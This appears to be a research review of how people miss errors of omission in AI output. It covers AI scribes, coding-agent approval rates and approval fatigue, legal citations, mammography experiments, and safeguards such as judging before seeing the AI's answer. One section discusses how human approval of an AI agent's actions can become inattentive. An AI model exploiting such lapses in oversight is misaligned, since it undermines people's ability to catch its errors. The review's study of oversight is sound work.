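Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 notes produced. An AI model searched each note twelve times for possible errors. A panel of models then checked the more important ones against the transcript, with instructions to reject any where they could reasonably defend the note. At least one error survived these checks in 177 notes (31.3%).

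Errors of omission appeared in 15.4% of the notes. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note included a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice based on this diagnosis, not the diagnosis itself.

The products are in commercial use, but these notes are not from real patient care. The consultations were simulated or scripted, and the scribes had no patient records to draw on, so they often invented a patient's name or sex, or turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. Without those two kinds of error, the rate falls to 24.8%. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. Both also accepted as genuine every one of the 13 rejected candidates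 that the researchers had mixed in. Either the panel was stricter than the clinicians, or people who are asked to confirm an error tend to confirm it. (The researchers work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI.)

Three earlier audits found that omissions made up most of the errors in such notes:

| Audit | Notes | How the auditors identified a missing fact | Omissions as a share of errors |
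|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) | 42 by ChatGPT-4 | Compared the note with a list of key facts | 86.3% |
| Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) | 44 by two scribes | Trainee doctors who had read the script aloud reviewed the note | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) | 70 by five scribes | Compared the note with a list of key facts | 76.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 by three scribes | Models proposed omissions and a panel tried to refute them | 23.1% |

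The four audits do not show that scribes have stopped leaving things out. An auditor can count something as missing only after deciding that it belonged in the note, and the auditors decided this in different ways.

In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg and colleagues had two clinical experts list the facts that a good note on each consultation should contain. Graders then marked each fact as correct, wrong or absent, so a longer list gave more chances to record an omission. One note left out that a patient with a hernia had no blood in their vomit, and another left out the recommendation to admit a patient with pneumonia to hospital. Both counted as omissions, although only the second would obviously endanger a patient.

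Anderson and colleagues reused the same 14 consultations and lists for *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, which partly explains why the two audits agree. The trainee doctors in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* had no list and relied on their own judgment of what was missing from a conversation they had just read aloud. Biro and colleagues found a 29-percentage-point gap between two products even with a single method, so some of the variation between audits probably reflects real differences between scribes.

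The panel in the 2026 census was much harder to convince, upholding 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model review 40 of the rejected omissions. According to the model, the panel rejected about two-thirds of them because it judged the fact unimportant or out of place in that kind of note. In another quarter, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That is a debatable reason to reject an omission, because a doctor who checks only the allergy list will miss a penicillin allergy recorded only in the history.

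The error rate an audit finds for an AI scribe can depend more on the auditor's instructions than on the scribe. The strict panel found at least one error in 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes. The researchers then gave one of the panel's models the same candidate errors and evidence, but told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose to 96.5%. Neither figure is the true rate, and a scribe's error rate means little unless the report also states the rule for what counts as an error.

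### From the scribe's omission to the clinician's

All of these figures count content omissions, and none of the four audits measured whether clinicians would have noticed them before signing the note. Biro and colleagues suspect that omissions are the hardest errors to catch because the clinician has to remember the missing detail, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 real notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. An omission was anything missing from the draft that the physician would have included when writing without the AI. Sixty-four drafts (18%) had at least one omission, and seven had one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

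This definition includes an unaided baseline, which makes it more useful here than a list of facts. But the raters were the same physicians who had seen the patients, so a clinician noticed all 64 omissions, at least when surveyed. If the physician had also forgotten the fact, the draft counted as complete, so the 18% excludes the cases that matter most for deference.

The number of omissions left in signed notes depends heavily on how many the physicians missed, which Taylor and colleagues could not measure. If the rated drafts were typical, about 150 of the 7,545 had a potentially serious omission. In the experiment on replies to patients, physicians missed about 70% of the omissions. At that rate, roughly 100 of these omissions would have remained in the signed notes, compared with about 15 if the physicians missed only 10%.

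Some of those facts might also be missing from a note written by hand. For a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger collection more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. We can't compare this result with the 31.3%, because the clinician-written notes did not go through a panel told to reject whatever it could. But it does mean that a clinician writing without AI would not necessarily have recorded a fact that is missing from a signed AI note.

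Human review can remove many errors from drafts. According to *For the record*, a 2026 review of documentation software in dentistry and wider healthcare, the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed them. However, speech recognition is meant to reproduce everything the speaker dictates, and a misheard word often looks wrong on the page. An AI scribe selects what to include, and when it leaves out a fact, the remaining sentences still read normally.

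### What edits can reveal

Hospitals and software companies automatically record what users change, but a user may check a draft and leave it unedited. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of a sample of 960 drafts completely unedited. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts in a separate sample that they rated. If the two samples were similar, physicians edited most of the drafts that needed no correction, and they could have read every unedited draft carefully and found nothing to fix.

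The average share of words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation may reflect vigilance, but specialty and writing style also matter. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% of the words, compared with 8% in family practice, perhaps because the scribe was less suited to ear, nose and throat notes.

Additions are a better sign of omissions than the total number of changes, because a clinician who adds a fact has probably noticed that it was missing. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per draft and deleted a median of zero across 248 drafts, so they evidently did not treat the drafts as complete. Some of the added words may have been examination findings or test results that nobody had said aloud, which the scribe could not have included.

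Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined the edits in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Of the edited passages, 40% involved changes to tests, procedures or orders, and 27% involved changes to medicines, often to add a dose or frequency. So clinicians do correct consequential details. But Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and they compared each draft with the final version, not with the consultation, so they could not detect facts missing from both versions.

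### Approvals of an AI agent's actions

Companies that run AI systems can observe far more people than a hospital can. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

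The 93% acceptance rate doesn't show that users are fatigued, though fatigue is plausible. Suppose ten of every 1,000 requests should be refused. A careful user might refuse all ten, and another 60 because they would rather do something else. An inattentive user who refused 7% of requests at random would stop, on average, fewer than one of the ten. Both users would have an acceptance rate of 93%. Anthropic could tell them apart only if it knew which requests should have been refused.

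A user who approves a request without comment may still have checked it carefully. Most requests may be harmless, and a user who reads one and agrees with it has no reason to comment. Users can also check the result later by running tests or reading the changed files, which a count of approvals does not include. However, a user who took ten seconds to approve a command may have spent that time looking at another window.

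New users of Claude Code let it approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), an account of a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. This may not mean that users become more deferential, because interruptions also become more common with experience, rising from 5% to about 9% of turns, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study.

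Experienced users may be switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This could be better supervision, because they no longer have to review hundreds of trivial requests. They may also be stepping in because they set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. An interruption shows only that the user noticed something. If the agent forgets to add a security check to a new program, there may be no action to interrupt.

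### How often users point out what is missing

Anthropic has also measured something closer to omission errors. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), it used its Claude models to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, recording whether users took steps such as questioning Claude's reasoning or identifying missing context. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

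| Behaviour by the user | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Asked for changes or built on earlier answers | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

Users pointed out fewer gaps in artifacts than in other answers (last row), even though they refined artifacts more often. This is unexpected because, across the whole sample, users who refined Claude's answers over several exchanges were four times as likely to identify missing context as those who didn't. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished, which would be consistent with deference to a fluent draft.

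The pattern also has more innocent explanations. People who explain their goal at the start may leave out less context. Some artifacts, such as the design of a web page, depend less on facts. A user can also find a gap by opening the program or showing the document to a colleague, but Anthropic sees only what the user types into the conversation. The company calls its findings correlational for these reasons. The analysis also has no independent record of what Claude left out, so a conversation in which it left nothing out gets the same label as one in which the user overlooked a serious gap.

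### What workers say about their own checking

Surveys can cover checks that leave no trace on a computer. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all of its output before using it. About as many said employees checked a fifth of it or less. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 47 countries, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

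These numbers are hard to compare. McKinsey's respondents often described other people's habits. The 66% can include people who only once sent an AI-written email without reading it, as well as people who never read anything the AI writes. Neither survey asked whether people compared the output with its source, so a worker who only reread a summary could truthfully report having reviewed it.

People's accounts of their own checking can also be wrong, as the airline pilots' were after the false fire warning. Workers may overstate how much they check because they know they are supposed to, and experienced workers may understate it because they don't count a quick glance as checking.

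Asking why people skip checks may be more useful than asking how often they do. A May 2026 Axios article, *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content. According to Axios, the main reason was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. If so, these workers were responding to their employers' priorities as much as to the AI, and making them more sceptical of it might achieve little. The article gives no sample size and does not explain how the researchers identified the main reason, so this is a lead to follow up rather than an established finding.

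### Missed checks in official investigations

Unlike surveys, accident investigations can sometimes establish that a problem existed, that a check would have exposed it, and that nobody checked. The classic case is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, in June 1995 on its way from Bermuda to Boston.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the accident, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose soon after departure. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and does not correct for wind or current. It sounded a brief alarm and displayed "DR" in small type, but the autopilot went on steering by the estimate. The officers regularly plotted the ship's position from the same receiver, so their charts showed it on course. About 34 hours after leaving Bermuda,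 the ship was 17 miles from where they thought it was.

A separate radio-navigation system on the bridge, Loran-C, gave the correct position the whole time, but the officers did not compare it with the GPS position. They also missed evidence outside the ship. One officer mistook a radar echo for a buoy he expected to pass, and another reported passing the next buoy although he had not seen it. The investigators blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated system, and also their training and the system's design. Nobody was injured. The failure is an unusually clear omission error because sailors without GPS would have had to find their position by one of the methods these officers neglected.

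A more recent case involved modern AI. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The same safety board found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian or predict her path. It gave the safety driver no warning until a fraction of a second before the impact. The driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone.

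The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. This is an estimate of how a driver would have done without the automation in one crash. It doesn't show how much of the inattention was due to the automation, because people also look at phones in ordinary cars. But the board treated complacency about automation as part of the problem and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter it.

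### Invented citations and the problem of what gets counted

Courts have documented many more failures to check AI drafts. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited cases that did not exist. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the lawyer had promised not to do it again and then, in a justice's words, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". A database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists more than 1,400 cases in which courts dealt with AI errors over three years. By spring 2026 the rate had levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter.

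An invented case in a brief is an overlooked error in a draft, which is a borderline category, so these decisions don't measure omission errors. They are good evidence that some people fail to check AI output even after a warning or a previous reprimand. They are weak evidence of how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI, and the database also includes people who represented themselves.

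Courts are also unusually good at exposing this mistake. Scientific American notes that proceedings are public and that lawyers face penalties for false claims. Unlike most documents, a court filing is read by an opposing lawyer, who is paid to challenge it and can look up a citation in minutes.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, tried to count such failures across all fields. They had three language models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. A report counted as overreliance only if all three models labelled it as a case of people using an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The number of these incidents rose as AI came into wider use, while their share of all reported incidents stayed steady over the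 decade to 2025.

Requiring unanimity guards against stray labels, and one of the researchers also checked the models' ratings. Hindsight is harder to guard against, because any checking is likely to look inadequate once an incident has done harm. The category also includes commission errors, which could make up most of the rising count.

An incident enters a database only after someone has noticed it, traced it to an AI system and made it public. Omissions are less likely to pass each stage. A client who loses because of a missing precedent, for example, may never learn that the precedent existed. Suppose that lawyers file 1,000 briefs that cite an invented case and 1,000 that leave out an important precedent because the AI did. If opponents or judges expose 40% of the inventions and 2% of the omissions, the public record will contain 400 inventions and 20 omissions, although the two errors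 were equally common.

The same bias affects trends in the reports. If AI programs stopped inventing cases but kept omitting precedents, the reports would nearly disappear even though the omissions continued. A rise in reports could come from more errors, more use of AI or more people looking for its mistakes. Finding the omissions would mean researching the law again for briefs that nobody had complained about.

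## Which tasks produce the most missed problems

Incident records can't show which tasks are worst, because they mostly contain errors that someone could easily expose. Experiments can provide better evidence, but they have to separate tasks where deferring to AI makes people miss more problems from tasks that are hard for everyone. To do this, researchers have to vary one property of the task and compare aided with unaided work at each level. They have done so for the amount of material to check, interruptions and the rarity of problems. The comparisons are weaker for the AI's reliability, open-ended tasks and expertise, and any effect of these on deference is largely inferred.

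### How hard the output is to verify

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the experiments and found that automation bias can occur even when people have only one task. Most human-factors researchers used to think it arose only when people had several at once. The single tasks where it occurred typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and had high verification complexity, meaning it took a lot of work to tell whether the automation was right. This fits the idea that people check less when checking takes more effort. But few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a control group, and diagnosis differs from monitoring in ways other than verification complexity.

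The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is a more direct test. Students did not make more attributable omissions in long cases, which had eight medicines to check, than in short cases, which had three. But those who opened the drug reference spent less time in it per medicine in the long cases. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, they spent 33.6% of their time in the reference on short cases and 19.5% on long ones. Given the median time per case, that is about a minute in both, or roughly 18 seconds per medicine in the short cases and 8 in the long ones.

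The amount of material may matter less than whether the source can settle the question. A drug reference lists a contraindication outright, but a faint shadow on a mammogram stays ambiguous however long someone looks at it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. Two shared the first readings, and the third did the second readings. With AI, the first readers dropped 30% of the findings they had rated 3 out of 5 for suspicion, and the second reader dropped 48%. For findings rated 4, the figures were 3% and 10%. Of the 161 dropped readings rated 3, 54 were of women who had cancer.

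Deference doesn't explain all of that gap, since the AI presumably agreed with the radiologists more often about obvious tumours. It may not explain all of the gap in the experiment on emissions figures either, where reviewers caught far more wrong digits than errors they could find only by applying a rule.

### How rare problems are

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one.

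Professionals also seem to miss more problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory session where half of the women had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, which could also have changed how they read. The images also had overlays from older detection software, so the radiologists were not strictly unaided.

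Rarity can raise misses even without an AI, so its effect on deference has to be measured against people working alone. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) makes this comparison. The researchers trained volunteers to find one type of cancer, which they had pasted into healthy mammograms. One group worked alone, and another had software that marked most of the cancers with a red box. When half of the images had a cancer, the group working alone missed 0.7% of cancers, and the group with software missed 1.7% of those without a box. When only 2% of images had one, the figures were 10.2% and 25.8%. A missing box therefore added one percentage point to the miss rate when cancers were common and nearly 16 when they were rare.

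The volunteers had good reason to behave this way. When cancers were common, about one in five images without a box had a cancer, compared with one in 188 when cancers were rare. But boredom may have contributed, because the group with the software looked at 5,000 images in the rare condition, while the unaided group looked at only 1,000.

The effect disappeared when volunteers had to look for several kinds of mass. Volunteers working alone missed 20% of rare cancers, and a different group using the software missed 16.3% of the rare cancers it left unmarked. But the group using the software also reported a mass in 32% of unmarked healthy images, compared with 13% for the unaided group. People who report more masses of any kind will miss fewer cancers, so this difference may have hidden misses caused by deference. The evidence that rarity increases deference is suggestive but mixed.

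An AI that removes obviously healthy cases would raise the cancer rate among the rest, but probably not by enough to matter. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes Wolfe's calculation that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing the half who are obviously healthy raises the rate only to 0.8%.

### How reliable the AI usually is

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) and others expect people to become less vigilant when AI rarely makes errors. Testing this requires many participants, because each one encounters few errors when the AI is very reliable.

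Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, recruited 645 volunteers to look for 12 cancers among 200 mammograms. Some had no computer aid, and others had one that correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. Volunteers with more accurate aids missed fewer cancers, but no group with an aid had a significantly different miss rate from the group without one. Telling volunteers how accurate the aid was did not change how many cancers they missed. These results combine the cancers the aid marked correctly with those it didn't. The most accurate aid failed to mark only two correctly, so volunteers could have become much worse at finding those two while still missing fewer cancers overall.

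A more reliable AI can therefore lead people to defer more, which makes each of its failures more dangerous, and still leave fewer problems undetected. In the earlier example of 1,000 problems, an AI with 90% sensitivity missed 100, and deference caused 30 misses. With 99% sensitivity, the AI would miss only ten. People alone would find seven of those, so even if they stopped looking entirely, deference would cause seven misses.

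People also adjust only modestly to errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

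Participants bid only 6 cents less for the opportunity to use the tool after five failures than after one. If they had expected it to keep succeeding at the same rate, the opportunity would have been worth 20 cents less, falling from 45 cents to 25. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have doubted their own ability as much as the tool's. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing an AI fail at something simple may therefore not make people much more suspicious of the rest of its work. But the bids measure willingness to use the tool, not missed errors. Participants also saw every failure, whereas people doing ordinary work get no such warning of an omission.

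### Other work at the same time

The results on workload conflict. Students in the flight simulation deferred while handling several tasks at once, which fits the view that people defer when they are busy. But the medical students deferred with only one task, and interruptions did not make them defer more. Faulty alerts raised their miss rate by 24.5 percentage points in interrupted cases and by 33.3 points in similar cases without an interruption.

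Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias is associated with cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. Yet a separate analysis of the prescribing experiment found that students who missed errors experienced less load than those who caught them. The lower load may be a result of not checking, since students who skip the drug reference have less to think about. The finding therefore doesn't mean that load protects people.

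Time limits might explain the conflict between the two experiments. In the flight simulation, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student busy with another task lost the chance to respond. A prescription stayed on the screen until the student came back to it. If so, a second task should increase omissions when problems are short-lived and have little effect otherwise. Researchers could test this by adding a second task to the prescribing experiment, with and without a deadline, and comparing students with and without alerts in each version.

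Having too little to do may also cause misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Someone who reviews hundreds of nearly perfect AI outputs may miss errors for a similar reason.

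### Open-ended tasks and expertise

Someone checking a summary for "anything important that is missing" has no list of things to look for. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *How did I miss that?*, a visual search study meant to model how radiologists overlook abnormalities they weren't asked about. Twelve people searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in broader categories. When category targets were rarer than specific ones, people missed 37.5% of the category targets and 5% of the specific ones. The gap disappeared only when category targets were four times as common.

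That study shows that loosely defined problems are hard to find, but it doesn't show that people defer more when looking for them, because no participant had an AI. If people find fewer of these problems on their own, there are also fewer that deference could make them miss. The idea that deference causes especially many omissions in open-ended tasks is therefore an inference, based mainly on how much work an independent check would take.

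PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes the evidence on expertise as conflicting. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted the AI's wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones did. But the NHS readers, who were also experienced, still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed.

The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues doesn't show whether experts defer to AI more than less experienced readers do, because it gives conflicting accounts of the readers' experience. With AI, the second reader dropped 41% of the cases they had previously flagged, and the first readers dropped 21%. A note to the results describes the second reader as more experienced, but according to the methods, that reader had more than five years' experience and the other two had more than ten.

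The findings may conflict partly because researchers count different things. Suppose an expert working alone finds 80% of problems and a novice finds 30%, and both find half as many when they use an AI that doesn't flag them. The expert's rate falls by 40 percentage points and the novice's by 15, so using the AI causes more omissions for the expert. But the expert still misses fewer problems in total, 60% compared with the novice's 85%.

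### The experiments side by side

The table covers problems that the AI failed to flag. The last column is the share of problems that people would have caught alone but missed with the AI.

| Experiment | Missed without AI | Missed with a silent AI | Difference | Share of catches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues: flight simulation | 3% | 41% | 38 points | 39% |
| Lyell and colleagues: prescribing | 49% | 78% | 29 points | 56% |
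| Alberdi and colleagues: mammograms, older software | 54% | 79% | 25 points | 54% |
| Taib and colleagues: mammograms, modern AI | 29% | 61% | 32 points | 45% |
| Kunar and colleagues: rare cancers of one type | 10% | 26% | 16 points | 17% |
| Kunar and colleagues: rare cancers among several kinds of mass | 20% | 16% | −4 points | None |
| Tufano and colleagues: code review | 50% of all defects | Not reported | Unknown | Unknown |

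The flight simulation had the largest drop in the number of problems caught, but the prescribing experiment had the largest proportional drop, because the medical students caught fewer problems without help.

The AI also failed at different rates, from 12 of 100 events in the flight simulation to half of the prescribing cases with alerts. The prescribing system's failures were not entirely "silent", because it raised a false alarm in every case where it failed to warn. The older mammography result is based on nine cancers, so a few different images could have changed its rank. A fair ranking would need the same people, an AI that fails equally often in each task, and problems that are equally hard to find unaided.

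### Missed problems compared with false alarms

When the aid failed, commission errors were more common than omission errors in the flight simulation (65% against 41%) but less common in the prescribing experiment (64% against 78%).

Subtracting the unaided rates removes this contradiction:

| Experiment | Omission errors added by the AI | Commission errors added by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation | +38 points | about +65 points |
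| Prescribing | +29 points | +57 points |
| Mammograms, older software | +25 points | −5 points |
| Mammograms, modern AI | +32 points | −18 points |

Medical students rarely left out a safe medicine unless the system gave a false alarm, but they often missed dangerous medicines even without alerts. Omission errors were therefore more common in total, although the faulty system caused about twice as many commission errors as omission errors. Looking up the evidence did not protect students from one type of error more than the other. About 46% of students made each type of error despite having opened the reference entry that contradicted the system.

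Mammography is the real exception, because readers with AI recalled fewer of the healthy women whose images had false marks. Differences between the two aids' signals could explain this. The flight aid told students which button to press, and 88 of its 94 prompts were right. A mark on a mammogram only draws attention to an area, and most marks in ordinary screening are false. Readers may learn to discount marks but still find their absence reassuring. Researchers could test this by showing the same AI output to one group as a mark and to another as a recommendation to recall, and by varying the share of false marks.

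Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest instead that the AI pulls readers towards its own threshold for flagging a case. In their cancer-rich set, radiologists reading without AI flagged 84% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy women. With AI, they flagged 78% and 15%. The AI alone flagged 69% and 4%. On this account, the AI made readers stricter, so they missed more cancers but also flagged fewer healthy women. After the final discussion of each case, readers with AI had missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and had found 16 that they had missed without it.

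If this is right, studies with many cancers exaggerate how far AI causes omissions in ordinary screening. The radiologists who originally screened these women had flagged 64% of those with cancer and 4% of the healthy ones. The AI's threshold for flagging was no higher than theirs, so using it would probably not have led them to recall fewer women. To test this explanation, researchers could give readers the same cancers in a cancer-rich set and in an ordinary one, with the AI's threshold set high or low. Readers who drift towards the AI's threshold should recall more women, both with and without cancer, when it is low. Readers who assume that unmarked scans are clear should keep missing unmarked cancers at either setting.

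### A tentative order of risk

No experiment supports a full ranking of tasks, so the order here is an inference. It covers problems that an AI fails to flag. Even a high-risk task could produce few misses if the AI is very reliable.

The riskiest task is probably reviewing an AI's summary or search results when the source is long, serious gaps are rare and there is no checklist of what a complete answer should include. Legal research and summaries of old patient records fit this description. The case for ranking them first is stronger when counting all missed problems than when counting only those caused by deferring to the AI, because people might overlook many of the same facts on their own. A doctor who has just seen the patient is at less risk because they can compare the summary with their memory of the consultation.

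Searching images for rare, ambiguous signs probably comes next. Measured losses were 25 to 32 percentage points, although the image sets contained a high proportion of cancers. Alert systems and instrument monitoring rank about the same, with losses of 29 and 38 points, even though people could have found the answer in an open reference or on a gauge beside the map.

Code review is harder to rank without separate results for the defects that the AI missed. People may notice a bug that crashes the program as soon as they run it, but a missing security check may go unnoticed, like a missing precedent in a legal brief.

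People probably miss the fewest problems when they compare a single stated value with a source on the same screen, or when they look for common, obvious targets. Reviewers of the emissions figures caught most wrong digits, and Kunar's volunteers lost only one percentage point when half the images had a cancer.

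## Tests of ways to make people check

Employers can decide when people see the AI's output, how much of it they see, and what happens if they miss something, and researchers have tested several such arrangements. Most of the tests counted commission errors, in which people accept a wrong AI answer. A practice that reduces those may not reduce omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the AI didn't flag. In Skitka's flight simulation, for example, training about both kinds of error reduced only commission errors, while a second crew member and a "Verify" prompt reduced neither.

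### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people reason about a decision when they would otherwise take a mental shortcut. In the simplest version, the person works through the case and records a judgement before opening the AI's output. For example, a radiologist would mark the suspicious areas on a mammogram before seeing the software's marks. Other versions make people pause before making a diagnosis, or name an alternative before accepting it.

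*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research in which such steps reduced overreliance compared with AI tools that only explained their suggestions. People often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. Overreliance here meant accepting a wrong suggestion, so this is evidence about commission errors.

Having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's output should also help with omission errors, because the AI's failure to flag a problem can't cut short a search they have already finished. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, offers some indirect support. It describes a study of 77 people who solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on the model least took care to understand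 the task first, while those who relied on it most tended to skip that step and copy whole paragraphs. But the study only observed these habits, and careful people may both read the task closely and doubt the AI without one causing the other.

People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can still abandon a correct judgement if they are allowed to revise it. Scientific American describes a drone-warfare simulation in which participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants' first judgements were mostly right, but they reversed them in most of the cases where the robot disagreed. Radiologists in the Milan mammography study were less easily swayed, but they still replaced a correct grade with the AI's wrong one in about a third of cases, almost as often as they followed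 a wrong grade they saw from the start.

Such revisions could cancel the benefit of judging first. The NHS readers detected 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they read alone, but 39% when they read with the AI. If they had judged first and then withdrawn a third of their correct findings because the AI had not marked them, they would have reported 47% of these cancers. If they had withdrawn half, they would have reported 36%, which is no better than the 39% they detected with the AI.

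People who already form their own view before consulting AI may not notice the effect. German trainee GPs interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically described doing this, then asking a language model to challenge their view of the case. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded", and the participants in the drone simulation might well have said the same.

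A first judgement therefore protects against omissions only if it is hard to withdraw. A hospital could let radiologists add findings after seeing the software's marks, but require a colleague's agreement before they remove one. Support for this rule is inferred from the reversal rates, and the rule would keep false alarms as well as correctly identified cancers.

Recording first judgements also gives the hospital an unaided baseline for every case, so it could count how often radiologists withdraw a finding that later proves right. The baseline may be slightly too low, since radiologists who know they will see the software's marks may put less effort into their first reading.

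Making a judgement before seeing the AI's output adds more time to some tasks than others. A radiologist has to read the mammogram anyway, so recording a judgement first takes little extra time. A doctor who wanted a full judgement of their own before seeing an AI-drafted letter would have to write the letter themselves.

### Independent double reading

In independent double reading, two readers, one of which can be an AI, assess the same case without seeing each other's results. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a discussion settles it.

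The second reader must not see the first result, because agreement is reassuring only if the second reader could easily have disagreed. In the earlier example, an AI passed 8,920 of 10,000 cases, and ten of those had a problem. A person who reads all 8,920 without knowing the AI's result might find seven of the ten problems and raise a false alarm on 5% of the problem-free cases. The cases that both passed would then contain three problems among about 8,470, or one in 2,800. If the person knew the AI's result and found only four of the problems, the rate would be one in 1,400. If the person copied the AI, it would stay at one in 892. In all three situations, the records would show that two readers cleared each case.

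In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement without this independence. Four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They always saw the first reader's marks. The first reader was a commercial AI system in a random half of the cases and one of five other radiologists in the rest. Separately, the researchers told the second reader in half of the cases whether the marks came from the AI or a person. The second reader could accept, remove or add marks, and made the final decision.

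These are the results for all 1,760 readings, counted by breast:

| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader's response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20 (38%) |
| Marked a cancer | 316 | Dismissed 13 (4%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Removed 193 (49%) |
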